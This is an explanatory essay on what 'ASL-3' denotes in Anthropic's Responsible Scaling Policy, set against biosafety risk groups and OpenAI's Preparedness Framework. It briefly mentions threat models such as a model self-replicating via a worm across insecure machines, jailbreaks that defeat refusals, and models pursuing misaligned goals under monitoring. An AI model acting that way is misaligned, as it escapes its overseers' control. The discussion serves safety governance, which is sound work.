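# What an AI safety level such as "ASL-3" refers to: the model's hazard, the required safeguards, or both

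## What a safety level names, and three ways to read one label

An AI safety level (ASL) is one of the numbered grades that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses to match its precautions to the danger its systems pose. The grades are part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary commitment about catastrophic risk. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) described a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by an AI model. Higher numbers correspond to both more dangerous models and stricter precautions. People in the field often apply the number to the model itself, as in "an ASL-3 model".

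Someone who calls a model "ASL-3" may mean one of three things. On the hazard reading, the model has crossed a capability threshold, meaning it can do some stated dangerous thing, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon. On the requirement reading, the developer must protect the model to the ASL-3 standard. On the protection reading, the developer does protect it to that standard. All three can be true of the same model, but anyone judging its risk would want to know which one the speaker means.

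A safety level can refer to a model's *hazard class*, which is how dangerous its capabilities are with no safeguards applied. It can also refer to the model's *required safeguards*, which are the protections a policy requires for that hazard class, or to its *safeguards in place*, which are the protections that cover it at a given time. These can change separately. Further training or better tools can raise the hazard class. Required safeguards change when the company rewrites its policy, and safeguards in place change when an engineer adds a filter or an attacker finds a way around one.

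### Risk groups and biosafety levels

The numbering comes from laboratory biology, which has two scales that each run from 1 to 4. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses both in the April 2024 edition of its guidelines for work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids.

A *risk group* classifies biological agents by what they can do to a healthy adult. Tulane University's *Classification of Human Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard* defines four groups. Group 1 agents are not associated with disease in healthy adults. Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and often preventable or treatable. Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease that may be preventable or treatable, and Group 4 agents cause serious or lethal disease that usually is not. Measles is in Group 2, tuberculosis in Group 3 and Ebola in Group 4.

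A *biosafety level* (BSL, or BL in the NIH guidelines) is a combination of laboratory practices, safety equipment and facilities. At Level 3, according to NIH's *Biosafety Level 3 (BL3)* (2024), staff have specific training with potentially lethal agents and handle infectious material inside safety cabinets or other containment devices. The organism itself is classified separately, by risk group.

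The risk group and biosafety level often match, but they need not. NIH lists HIV in Risk Group 3 but recommends only Biosafety Level 2 for work with blood, body fluids and tissue that may carry the virus. Laboratories that grow research quantities of HIV use a Level 2 facility with Level 3 practices and containment equipment. Industrial-scale work with the concentrated virus uses a Level 3 facility. The risk group stays the same, while the containment depends on the amount of virus and the work being done.

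*Brucella*, a genus of bacteria that infects livestock and the people who handle them, follows the same pattern. It is in Risk Group 3, and *Section VIII—Agent Summary Statements*, part of the biosafety manual of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), recommends Level 3 for all manipulation of cultures but Level 2 for routine handling of clinical specimens. Most laboratory infections with *Brucella* involve infected placental tissue or bacteria grown in large quantities. Dengue virus, by contrast, is in Risk Group 2 and laboratories may culture it at Level 2, but NIH recommends higher containment for experiments that inoculate animals or study transmission.

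The question "Is HIV a BSL-3 virus?" can't be answered well without knowing the laboratory procedure involved. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* has "protocol-driven risk assessment" as its core principle.

Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels "loosely" on biosafety levels, which grade precautions, rather than on risk groups. Since October 2024 its policy has defined an ASL as a set of precautions, whereas the 2023 version also let people call a model ASL-3 because of its capabilities. The phrase "an ASL-3 model", like "a BSL-3 virus", applies a grade for precautions to the thing the precautions contain.

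The analogy with biosafety levels is also imperfect because Anthropic had to number levels for systems that nobody had yet built, whereas biologists could study the worst known pathogens before deciding how to contain them. Anthropic compared the exercise to building an airplane while flying it.

### What developers test for and what the safeguards do

A frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, needs some counterpart to the risk group to know which precautions to apply. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May 2025 and which the company has since replaced, used capability thresholds in two domains. One threshold, CBRN-3, concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate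 science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Another, AI R&D-4, concerned AI research, and a model reached it if it could take over the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. Cyber attacks were on a watch list but had no threshold, so a model could be dangerous in that domain without reaching one.

Nobody can read a capability off a finished model; testers have to draw it out. Under version 2.2 the company first checked whether a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had examined in full. Either of two conditions settled this: a fourfold or greater gain in effective compute (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power), or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques. The fuller assessment then had several parts:

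- Testers mapped the threat models, that is, who might cause harm with the model, by what route, and which missing skill currently holds them back.
- They ran tests of the relevant skills and checked that a poor result came from the model and not from a badly designed test.
- They tried to get the best performance they could, with the tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker might have.
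- They forecast informally how far the results might improve before the next round.

Testers did this on versions of the model without safety mechanisms such as harmlessness training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens would fail a test of pathogen knowledge even if an attacker could get that knowledge by removing the refusals. The hazard class therefore has to be based on tests of the unprotected model, because a developer who tested only the guarded product could not separate its hazard from the effect of its safeguards.

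The safeguards come in two kinds. A *deployment standard* protects against misuse by people who have access to the model, whether customers or employees. At ASL-3 it has to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and Anthropic asked for several layers: the model's own refusals, monitoring, and quick fixes for jailbreaks (prompts or techniques that get past the refusals). A *security standard* protects against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Even strong deployment safeguards are of little use once the weights are stolen, because the thief can run the model on other machines, out of reach of the developer's monitoring, and can probably remove the refusals with a little more training.

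ASL-2 and ASL-3 differ most clearly in their security requirements. An ASL-2 system has to stop most opportunistic attackers, while an ASL-3 system has to be highly protected against criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and most insiders. ASL-3 does not require stopping a state programme that specifically targets the company, or the ten or so non-state groups with comparable resources.

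A model can need one half of the ASL-3 protections without the other. Under version 2.2, a model that reached CBRN-3 needed both the deployment and the security standard at ASL-3. A model that reached AI R&D-4 needed only the security standard, along with a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals. The policy also allowed trusted users to have a version with reduced safeguards if other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, gave equivalent assurance. The same model could therefore have different protections for different people, much as different laboratories handle HIV under different protections. So even when "ASL-3" refers to protections, the label doesn't specify which half the speaker means or whose access it covers.

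### Four cases

Suppose, for simplicity, that there is one threshold and that both halves of the safeguards are always at the same level. A model is either above or below the threshold, and its safeguards are either at level 3 or at level 2. The table shows whether "This is an ASL-3 model" is true in each of the four cases.

| True capability | Safeguards in place | Hazard reading | Protection reading | Name of the case |
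|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | Level 3 | True | True | Matched at level 3 |
| Above the threshold | Level 2 | True | False | Under-protected |
| Below the threshold | Level 3 | False | True | Over-protected |
| Below the threshold | Level 2 | False | False | Matched at level 2 |

The sentence is true in two cases under the hazard reading and in two under the protection reading, but only one case makes it true under both. A listener who accepts the sentence without knowing which reading the speaker intends can rule out only the last row. The model could still be under-protected or over-protected, and those two cases call for opposite reactions.

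The dangerous case is a model with weaker safeguards than its level requires. This can happen innocently, because a developer may learn that a model has crossed the threshold before the stronger protections are ready. Version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain responses or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those were not enough, the company was to replace the model with a less capable one or, where the problem was theft, delete the weights. It expected to need these stronger steps only rarely. While interim measures were in use, "ASL-3 model" would correctly describe the model's hazard and the protection it required, but the ordinary ASL-3 safeguards would not be in place.

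Over-protecting a model is expensive and inconvenient. Anthropic estimates that the security standard alone would occupy roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees. But if capability is hard to measure, a cautious developer will sometimes over-protect a model on purpose, and it would be odd to call that a failure.

The requirement reading has no column in the table because whether a model counts as ASL-3 under it depends on the policy as well as the model. If a policy required level-3 safeguards for all models above the threshold and no others, this reading would agree with the hazard reading in every row. Version 2.2 was stricter. It committed the company to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless the company could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. This is called *precautionary activation*, and Anthropic did it with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Such a model must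 have ASL-3 safeguards, and may well have them, but nobody has established that it has ASL-3 capabilities, so it could belong in the first or third row of the table.

### True and assessed capability

The left-hand column of the table gives the model's true capability, which no developer observes directly. Developers rely on an assessment, which can end in three ways: a convincing case that the model is well below the threshold, a finding that it has reached the threshold, or neither. Under version 2.2, the last two outcomes led to the same safeguards. Anthropic expected that there might be a substantial period in which it could neither show that a model was close to a threshold nor rule out the risk.

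Mistakes in the other direction are harder to notice. The testers may overlook a threat model or prompt the model less skilfully than a determined attacker would. Someone may also discover a better technique a month after the tests and get more out of the same weights. The company tried to leave a margin for such gains but acknowledged that estimating them was very difficult. If a model is above the threshold but the assessment puts it below, the developer will describe it as ASL-2 and give it ASL-2 safeguards. This looks like the matched case in the last row, but the model is under-protected. The interim measures do not apply, because they begin only when the developer finds that the model needs more protection.

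Biologists also reclassify hazards. NIH used to treat SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, as a Risk Group 3 agent. Virginia Tech's *Updated Guidance Regarding Risk Group of SARS-CoV-2* explains that the agency moved it to Group 2, in line with a CDC review of the virus's current characteristics and its impact on the population. A hazard class can thus change because people learn more about the agent or because the world around it has changed. Anthropic allowed for the second possibility in 2023, saying that a model that first merited ASL-3 measures might later drop to ASL-2 if defences against, say, biological attack improved. But it ruled out lowering a model's level because competitors' models already posed the same danger.

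The safeguards column needs the same caution. A developer tests its protections by attacking them, or by paying others to, and concludes from the results that they meet the standard. If an outsider then finds a jailbreak that the testers missed, the protections were weaker than the developer believed, and a model that everyone had placed in the first row of the table may have belonged in the second since its release.

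## The case for one label for both hazard and safeguards

Anthropic deliberately used one number for both hazard and safeguards in version 1.0 of its policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. In a footnote, it said that "ASL-N" primarily meant a specific set of safety measures, as "BSL-N" does for laboratories, but that it was "colloquially useful" to call a model ASL-N if its capabilities merited those measures. In this usage, an ASL-3 model has capabilities that require ASL-3 measures and none that merit ASL-4 measures.

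The footnote gives priority to the measures, while the main text mostly gives priority to the models. The sentence that carries the footnote defines ASL-2 as a class of models, namely those that show early signs of dangerous abilities without yet posing a risk of catastrophe. Anthropic defined an ASL-3 model by capabilities too. A model qualified if it could do either of two things, immediately or after further work costing less than 1 percent of its total training cost:

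- It could substantially increase the risk that someone deliberately causes a catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already make possible.
- It could show early signs of replicating itself without human help, which meant passing at least half of a set of test tasks. One task was to write a worm that spreads a language model agent across poorly secured machines. Each task would take a human expert about two to eight hours, and one success in ten tries counted as a pass.

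Refusals did not affect the classification, because Anthropic meant ASL-3 to "characterize the model's underlying knowledge and abilities". "ASL-3" therefore refers to a hazard class in the main text but primarily to safeguards in the footnote.

The summary table in version 1.0 uses one label for both hazard and required safeguards. Each level's row lists the dangerous capabilities, the measures required for storing the model's weights, and the measures required for using the model. The table has no column for safeguards already in place, which are mentioned only in short notes under the level names: ASL-2 was Anthropic's "current safety level", and the company was still preparing the measures for ASL-3.

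The public announcement mixed the two senses in the same way. Anthropic explained the levels as kinds of system and, one paragraph later, wrote of "ASL-2 measures" and "ASL-3 models". Outsiders adopted the hazard sense. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think tank's comparison of company policies with British government guidance, counts a model as ASL-4 if its risk before any mitigation exceeds the company's chosen threshold.

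### What a single number is good for

The single label can be defended even if hazard and protection are different things, because in Version 1.0 it linked a separate test for each. To classify a model, testers asked what it could do without its safety features. The model could be released only if experts attacked the complete product, with harmlessness training and misuse detection switched on, and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. Anyone who knew a model's classification therefore also knew which release test applied.

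A single label makes the link between hazard and safeguards easy to explain. *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023) presents each level as an if-then rule. If a system shows certain dangerous capabilities, Anthropic will not deploy it or train more powerful models until certain safeguards are in place. Amodei, the company's chief executive, said in one sentence that an ASL-3 model is by definition inherently capable of giving dangerous information and that the deployed versions must never give it. The sentence uses both senses of the label and is still clear. With separate scales for hazard and safeguards, he would have needed two numbers and a rule for which pairs are acceptable.

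Publishing its levels early also makes it harder for a company to weaken them later, when a product is finished and every week of delay costs money. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) argued that specifying intolerable test results in advance helps to stop production pressure from relaxing standards, while accepting that this might produce "somewhat crude or arbitrary thresholds". This comes close to a general defence of rough tiers, since it accepts that a threshold may be badly placed as long as it is hard to move.

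But that argument supports fixed thresholds, and a company could fix its thresholds while giving hazard and safeguards different names. The shared name gives outsiders something they can remember and ask about. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post by Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of the policy, recalled that Anthropic employees had presented the policy as an explicit commitment he should hold the company to, in contrast to vaguer promises about not advancing the state of AI capabilities. This is one person's memory, and it concerns the whole policy rather than the label, but it suggests that people outside the company treated the policy as binding.

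The label can also turn safeguards into launch requirements. Amodei advised other companies to write the protocols into their product and research plans, so that missing a safety deadline would directly affect their ability to keep training and shipping models. He said Anthropic's teams for security, red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) and interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of finishing the ASL-3 measures before the first ASL-3 model arrived. By May 2024, around 8 percent of Anthropic's employees worked on security or something close to it. A manager who hears that the next model may be ASL-3 learns from that one label both that the model is dangerous and that there is a list of work to finish before launch.

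### What Anthropic says worked

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that the policy had become the "internal forcing function" it had hoped for, making its own staff treat safeguards as conditions for training and launching models. To comply with the ASL-3 deployment standard, the company had built increasingly accurate classifiers, separate models that screen what users ask and what Claude answers, mainly for help with chemical and biological weapons. It had put the whole ASL-3 standard into effect in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost.

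The company also pointed to effects elsewhere, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopting broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first version, and some companies adding their own classifiers against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since started to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. The same review listed things that had not worked, which Anthropic gave as reasons for restructuring the policy.

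This is Anthropic's assessment of its own policy, made in a post announcing the replacement. Outsiders can check parts of it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, and agree that these frameworks became a foundation for regulation. It is harder to tell how much of this Anthropic caused. The company credited the idea of a responsible scaling policy to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous autonomy, and said that its commitments were also in the spirit of emerging government proposals. Other companies were exposed to the same ideas and governments. Anthropic might also have built classifiers without any policy, since no company wants its product to help someone make a weapon.

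These successes are good evidence for publishing thresholds and tying them to safeguards, but weak evidence for giving both the same name. Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect seven months after it had officially narrowed the term to mean safeguards only, so the if-then rule still worked as a forcing function without the double meaning.

### When one label loses no information

A single label is as informative as separate labels if three conditions hold:

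- **Known capability.** The developer knows what the model can do, so its assessment matches the truth.
- **Uniform safeguards.** Every hazard at a given level calls for the same safeguards.
- **No mismatch.** No model exists without the safeguards that match its level.

If all of these hold, a listener who hears "ASL-3" can infer that the model is above the threshold, that the policy requires the ASL-3 measures, and that the developer has applied them. The under-protected and over-protected cases from the previous section never occur. The hazard, requirement and protection readings then agree about every model, so a second label would add no information.

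If a model's capability isn't known, the label gives the developer's estimate, which may be wrong. If models at the same level need different safeguards, someone who knows the level still doesn't know which protections a given model needs. This happens in laboratory biology, where knowing that HIV is in Risk Group 3 doesn't settle how a laboratory should handle it. If a developer's safeguards don't match the model's level, someone who knows how dangerous the model is may still be wrong about how well the developer protects it.

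### How the promise to pause was supposed to prevent a mismatch

The first two conditions depend on how good the tests are and on which threats the developer faces. A mismatch is more within a company's control. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling up its models, or to delay releasing them, whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to comply with the corresponding safety procedures. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's reply to the British government's request for such policies, calls this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. If a developer never trains or releases a model that its safeguards don't cover, the capabilities and the safeguards have the same number, and calling the model by that number is not misleading.

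Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous, so that it could stop in time. The tests were meant to trigger while the model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the real threshold. Anthropic planned to repeat them after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

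A model that just misses triggering the tests may have four times as much effective compute by the next round, but it would need six times as much to reach the danger threshold. The tests would then trigger while the model is still a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, short of that threshold. If the testing interval were longer than the buffer, a model could go from passing as safe to being dangerous between two rounds.

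What happened next depended on how ready the safeguards were. If the containment measures for the next level (mainly security against theft) already existed, staff had to activate them before continuing. If not, they had to pause training and analyse the model:

- If the tests had been too cautious and the model was not close to the next level of risk, the company would write new tests, update the policy and continue.
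- If the model was close, training would stay paused until the company had defined the following safety level and put the containment measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the threshold, staff would lock down the weights at once, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them.
- If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, the company would stop supplying it to new customers and look for serious risks among existing ones. It expected that it would usually not need to withdraw the model.

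The last two cases are mismatches, which Anthropic promised to prevent but also sensibly planned for. So even under version 1.0, an "ASL-3 model" might have lacked ASL-3 safeguards for a while.

The buffer would also leave some models over-protected even if the plan were carried out perfectly, because a model that triggers the tests gets ASL-3 containment before it has ASL-3 capabilities.

The promise had an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version and dropped the pause commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. They think the promise had made it more damaging to Anthropic's reputation to release a model without adequate safeguards, though they had already doubted that the company would pause. If they are right, the promise discouraged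 a mismatch between hazard and safeguards but did not rule one out.

### How the conditions fail

In version 1.0, Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could truly put an upper bound on what a generative model can do. In May 2024 it added that there is no clear distinction between trying extremely hard to draw out a dangerous ability and training the model to have it. The 1 percent rule resolved this with an arbitrary cutoff. A model that needed 2 percent of its training cost to become dangerous was not an ASL-3 model, even though a thief with enough money could have made it dangerous.

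Even good tests help only if staff run them as planned. In October 2024, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* reported that the company had taken three extra days to complete some evaluations and had used a different set from the placeholders in its policy. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems right for the three-day delay. But a label reflects only the last round of tests, so a longer delay could leave it out of date.

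Uniform safeguards did not last in Anthropic's own policy. Under Version 1.0, a model could reach ASL-3 through either misuse or self-replication, and the same measures applied to both. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that self-replication abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not require the ASL-3 standard and would instead prompt further testing and faster preparation of safeguards. So a model could have been ASL-3 by the original definition without needing ASL-3 safeguards. In March 2025 the company went further and wrote that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

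Mismatches can arise when a model improves faster than its developer expected, an attacker defeats a safeguard that used to work, or executives decide they can't pause. The buffer helps with the first, but only if the developer can say how large it is. Anthropic later dropped the sixfold figure because the science of evaluations was not mature enough for anyone to predict confidently the precise buffer needed.

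Separate labels would not fix all of this. If a developer underestimates a model's hazard, a separate hazard label will be wrong too. Separate labels help most when a developer has to tell others that a model's hazard level and safeguard level differ, or that different hazards need different protections.

### A rough label that people use

Defenders of the single label can also point out that a precise label is useless if people ignore it. A model might have two dangerous capabilities, one in biology and one in AI research, and separate standards for deployment and security. A full description would then list two hazard classes, two required standards and two standards in place. Few executives, journalists or legislators will remember all six entries, and most will say "a level-3 model" instead. On this view, it is better for the company to define that shorthand, as Anthropic did in its footnote,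 than to let everyone invent their own.

The argument is plausible, but it depends on how people use the label. An engineer at Anthropic who hears "ASL-3" can look up whether the classifiers are ready, but a customer or legislator usually can't, and the state of the safeguards may be the main thing they want to know. The evidence that staff rallied around the levels comes from Anthropic's description of its own teams, and it does not compare one label with two. Biologists keep risk groups and biosafety levels separate, which suggests that trained users can handle two labels, though it is weaker evidence about the general public.

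The single label worked best when Anthropic introduced it. In September 2023 the company classed Claude 2 as ASL-2 and believed every other frontier language model was probably ASL-2 too. Because the models were all below the first serious threshold and shared one set of measures, it made little practical difference whether "ASL-2" meant the hazard or the safeguards.

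## The case for naming hazard and safeguards separately

Anthropic dropped the double meaning in version 2.0 of its policy, which took effect on 15 October 2024. The change log says that "ASL" now refers to groups of technical and operational safeguards, whereas it "previously also referred to models". Two new terms cover the rest of what the label used to mean. A capability threshold is the point at which protections have to improve, and the required safeguards are the standard that then applies. Anthropic said the change let it target safeguards at specific capabilities instead of broad categories of model.

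Anthropic changed its wording elsewhere to match. In 2023 it classed Claude 2 as ASL-2, but in 2024 it wrote that all its models "must meet" the ASL-2 standards. The glossary describes the ASL-3 standard as the safeguards a model needs when Anthropic cannot certify that ASL-2 is appropriate.

Anthropic also reports on hazard and safeguards separately. A Capability Report presents the case that a model is far enough from each threshold to stay under its present standard, and a Safeguards Report presents the case that the protections meet the required standard. Both go to the chief executive and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Staff repeated the full capability tests when a model became notably more capable, whereas Anthropic promised in version 2.2 of the policy to review and re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. A single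 label for both would have to change whenever either report did, and readers would not know which one had changed.

The two terms are still connected, because Anthropic defined a capability threshold as a level of ability at which risk rises meaningfully if the model stays under its existing safeguards. Each threshold therefore marks the point where the safeguards need to change. Risk groups in biology are more independent of laboratory safeguards, because their definitions refer only to the disease.

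### Four thresholds and what each one requires

In version 2.0 the thresholds had no numbers, and only one covered AI research. In version 2.1 (March 2025), Anthropic split that threshold in two and added a second weapons threshold. Version 2.2 kept the resulting table, which is summarized below.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Deployment standard | Security standard | Written case on misalignment |
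|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain a weapon and use it | ASL-3 | ASL-3 | No |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 expected | ASL-4 expected | No |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Nothing above the baseline | ASL-3 | Yes |
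| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | Nothing specified | ASL-4 at least | Expected |

In the simplest row, CBRN-3, Anthropic asked for both halves of ASL-3 because the ability could greatly increase the number of people able to cause mass harm, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve to the same extent. To judge whether a model's help is significant, testers compare what attackers could do with full access to the model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023. They assume an attacker with funding and up to a year to spend but no initial expertise. Anthropic admitted that this comparison is hard to make in practice. Still, the fixed 2023 baseline keeps the threshold from shifting as better tools become common.

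The same reasoning explains why ASL-3 security does not have to stop a state programme that targets the company. Anthropic left such attackers out because further testing should confirm that the model would add little to what they can already do. The required safeguards depend on who would gain from the model rather than on how dangerous it is overall.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined the CBRN-4 threshold fairly precisely, as the ability to lift a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 for both deployment and security at that threshold, but it had not yet written down what ASL-4 involved and promised to add more information later. If one label had covered both the hazard and the safeguards, readers might have assumed that the safeguards were equally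 settled.

The AI R&D-4 row adds a different kind of requirement to ASL-3 security. Anthropic promised a written case that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. The case was to draw on evidence about the model's abilities and alignment, and on measures such as monitoring. Because it concerns what the model itself might do, raising the deployment or security standard by a level would not replace it.

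AI R&D-5 depends on the pace of the whole field. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and early 2024 the computing power used to train leading models grew about 4.2-fold a year. It estimated that better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8 a year and, more informally, that improvements made after training contributed a factor of 3. Together these give about 35-fold growth a year. The threshold is two years of such progress in one year, which is a 1,225-fold increase (35²) that Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. Anthropic considers the threshold reached if it observes or projects that increase in the effective compute of the world's most capable model, whoever built it.

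A single number can summarise these requirements only if each level includes everything required at the level below, which is not true of CBRN-3 and AI R&D-4. A model that reaches only CBRN-3 needs the ASL-3 deployment standard but no written case, while a model that reaches only AI R&D-4 needs the written case but no deployment standard above the baseline. If both models get the same number, people can't tell from it which requirements apply. If one gets a higher number, people will assume that it has protections it may lack.

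There are also more possible packages of safeguards than levels. A model can be below both weapons thresholds, at CBRN-3, or at CBRN-4, and it can be in any of three corresponding positions on AI research, so there are nine combinations. If deployment stays at the baseline wherever the table names nothing higher, the weapons domain alone determines the deployment standard, the stricter of the two domains determines security, and the AI research domain determines whether the model needs a written case. The nine combinations then produce eight different packages, or nine if AI R&D-5 turns out to need security above ASL-4.

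Keeping one number by giving every model the strictest safeguards in every category would impose some safeguards that don't address a model's risk. A model whose only dangerous ability is automating AI research would get filters against biological weapons, which would block some legitimate biologists without reducing the risk that triggered the upgrade. Every level would also have to require the written case, even for models that are dangerous only because of what their users might do. Still, this approach would be simple and safe, and a company with few models might prefer it.

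Decisions inside the company also depend on different columns. If a model needed ASL-3 security and did not have it, version 2.2 barred Anthropic from training models of comparable or greater ability until it did. In a footnote, the company added that meeting the security standard was enough to resume training, even if the deployment standard was not ready. Someone deciding whether to continue training therefore needs different information from someone deciding whether to release the model, and "we are at ASL-3" is not enough for either decision.

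### A threshold numbered 4 and a standard numbered 3

Version 2.2 kept the two concepts separate but used the same numbers for both. CBRN-3 leads to ASL-3 and CBRN-4 was expected to lead to ASL-4, so a reader would naturally assume that a threshold's number always matches the number of the standard it requires. This doesn't hold for the AI research thresholds, where AI R&D-4 requires ASL-3 security and AI R&D-5 requires at least ASL-4.

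Some readers did confuse the numbering of the thresholds with that of the safeguards. In online discussions around the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, someone defending the policy on Anthropic's behalf listed AI R&D-4 together with CBRN-4 as the company's ASL-4 thresholds. Others pointed out that AI R&D-4 leads to the ASL-3 standard, and some said the numbering had confused them as well. The mistake makes reaching AI R&D-4 look like a bigger step than it was. Anthropic had just put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect, so a later model that reached AI R&D-4 would have needed no new security or deployment measures, only the written case on misalignment.

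Anthropic's change log for version 2.1 does not explain the numbers. When the company announced version 2.0, it said that the AI research threshold might call for ASL-4 or higher, and in the policy itself it set ASL-3 security as a minimum but expected to need more. When Anthropic split the threshold a few months later, the lower of the two new thresholds may have kept the 4 for that reason, even though it required ASL-3. This is a guess, but it fits the order of the documents.

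The separate table also made it easier to object to specific safeguard requirements. Some readers noticed that AI R&D-4 required no added safeguards against misuse, and one worried even more about misuse at that level than about misalignment. The gap would include use inside the company, where a model that can do a researcher's work would be most tempting to misuse. The critics may be wrong about how serious the gap is, but they could point to the column where they wanted a stricter entry. That would have been harder if the policy had only called such a model "ASL-4".

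### What biologists wrote about equating the two scales

Biosafety specialists have long warned against conflating hazard with safeguards. The NIH guidelines treat risk groups, comprehensive risk assessment and containment under separate headings. A laboratory first finds the agent's risk group, then considers how staff will handle the agent, how much they will use, how it spreads and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. By default, the containment level has the same number as the risk group, but the assessment can raise or lower it. UTHealth Houston, for example, writes in its summary of the rules that experiments which put recombinant molecules into Risk Group 2 agents will "usually" take place at Level 2.

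The fifth edition of *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2009), which CDC publishes with NIH, also treats risk groups as correlated with biosafety levels but not equivalent to them. A risk assessment determines how closely the two match in a given case. St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups*, a page for its laboratory workers, repeats the point almost word for word. For the sixth edition, CDC explained that a fixed table would not be enough because no single document can identify every combination of risks and protections that laboratories might face.

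The people doing the work are part of that combination. ASPR's *Risk Groups*, a page from the US government's office for health emergencies, lists the laboratory worker's health and training among the things to consider, along with the laboratory's equipment and design. None of these is a property of the microbe. An AI developer's safeguards similarly depend on who has access and how well the monitoring works.

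An older version of the World Health Organization's (WHO) guidance, reproduced in Alfaisal University's *classification of infective microorganisms by risk group*, had a table that "relates but does not 'equate'" the two scales. The WHO also told countries to draw up their own lists of risk groups, because an organism's danger depends partly on local immunity, the insects or animals that carry it, and sanitation. The same organism could therefore have different hazard classes in different countries.

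In the fourth edition of WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual*, published in 2020, the organisation stopped organising its advice around fixed levels. It explained that grading agents and laboratories on parallel scales had led people to believe that an agent's risk group corresponds directly to a biosafety level, when the actual risk also depends on the procedure and on the competence of the staff. Laboratories now start from a risk assessment with five steps:

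1. They gather information about the agent and the planned work.
2. They evaluate the risks.
3. They develop a strategy for controlling them.
4. They select the control measures and put them in place.
5. They review both the risks and the measures.

Every laboratory meets core requirements and adds heightened measures where its assessment shows they are needed. Only the most dangerous work needs maximum containment.

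This precedent supports separate names, since in both the American and WHO manuals hazard alone does not determine protection. But WHO had warned readers not to equate the hazard and protection scales, and it concluded that many did so anyway. If a warning in the manual was not enough for trained laboratory staff, a line in a company's change log may not be enough for everyone who reads about AI. WHO responded by giving up the matching levels, which is closer to replacing a label than to adding a second one.

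### Before and after, target and achieved

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) scored each model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. Each category received one score before mitigations and another after. A model could be released only if it scored medium or lower after mitigations, and developed further only if it scored high or lower. But a score of high or above *before* mitigations was enough to require tighter security against theft.

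OpenAI sensibly scored risk before and after mitigation separately, since customers use the model with its safeguards on and a thief can remove them. Outsiders who saw both scores could tell a harmless model from a dangerous one that OpenAI had protected well. The distinction also matters for the IAPS proposal, which grades models by their risk before mitigation. It sets the ASL-3 threshold at a hundredth of the ASL-4 threshold, so confusing risk before mitigation with risk after it could easily move a model by a whole level.

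The weakness of OpenAI's scheme was that it used one scale for two different questions. "High before mitigations" describes what a model can do. "Medium after mitigations" partly describes how well filters and refusals hold up against attackers, so a newly published jailbreak can change the score overnight even though the model is the same. Because both scores used the same four labels, a person who quoted only the second made a dangerous model sound like a moderately capable one.

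OpenAI replaced the scheme in April 2025. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before release, and a model that reaches Critical must also have them during development. OpenAI describes these safeguards in a Safeguards Report, separate from its Capabilities Report, and no longer gives the model a second score. Anthropic's reports have nearly the same names, but "ASL-3" has referred to a set of safeguards in its policy since 2024, while OpenAI's "High" is a hazard class. Asking whether a "High" model is more dangerous than an "ASL-3" one therefore compares a capability with a set of precautions.

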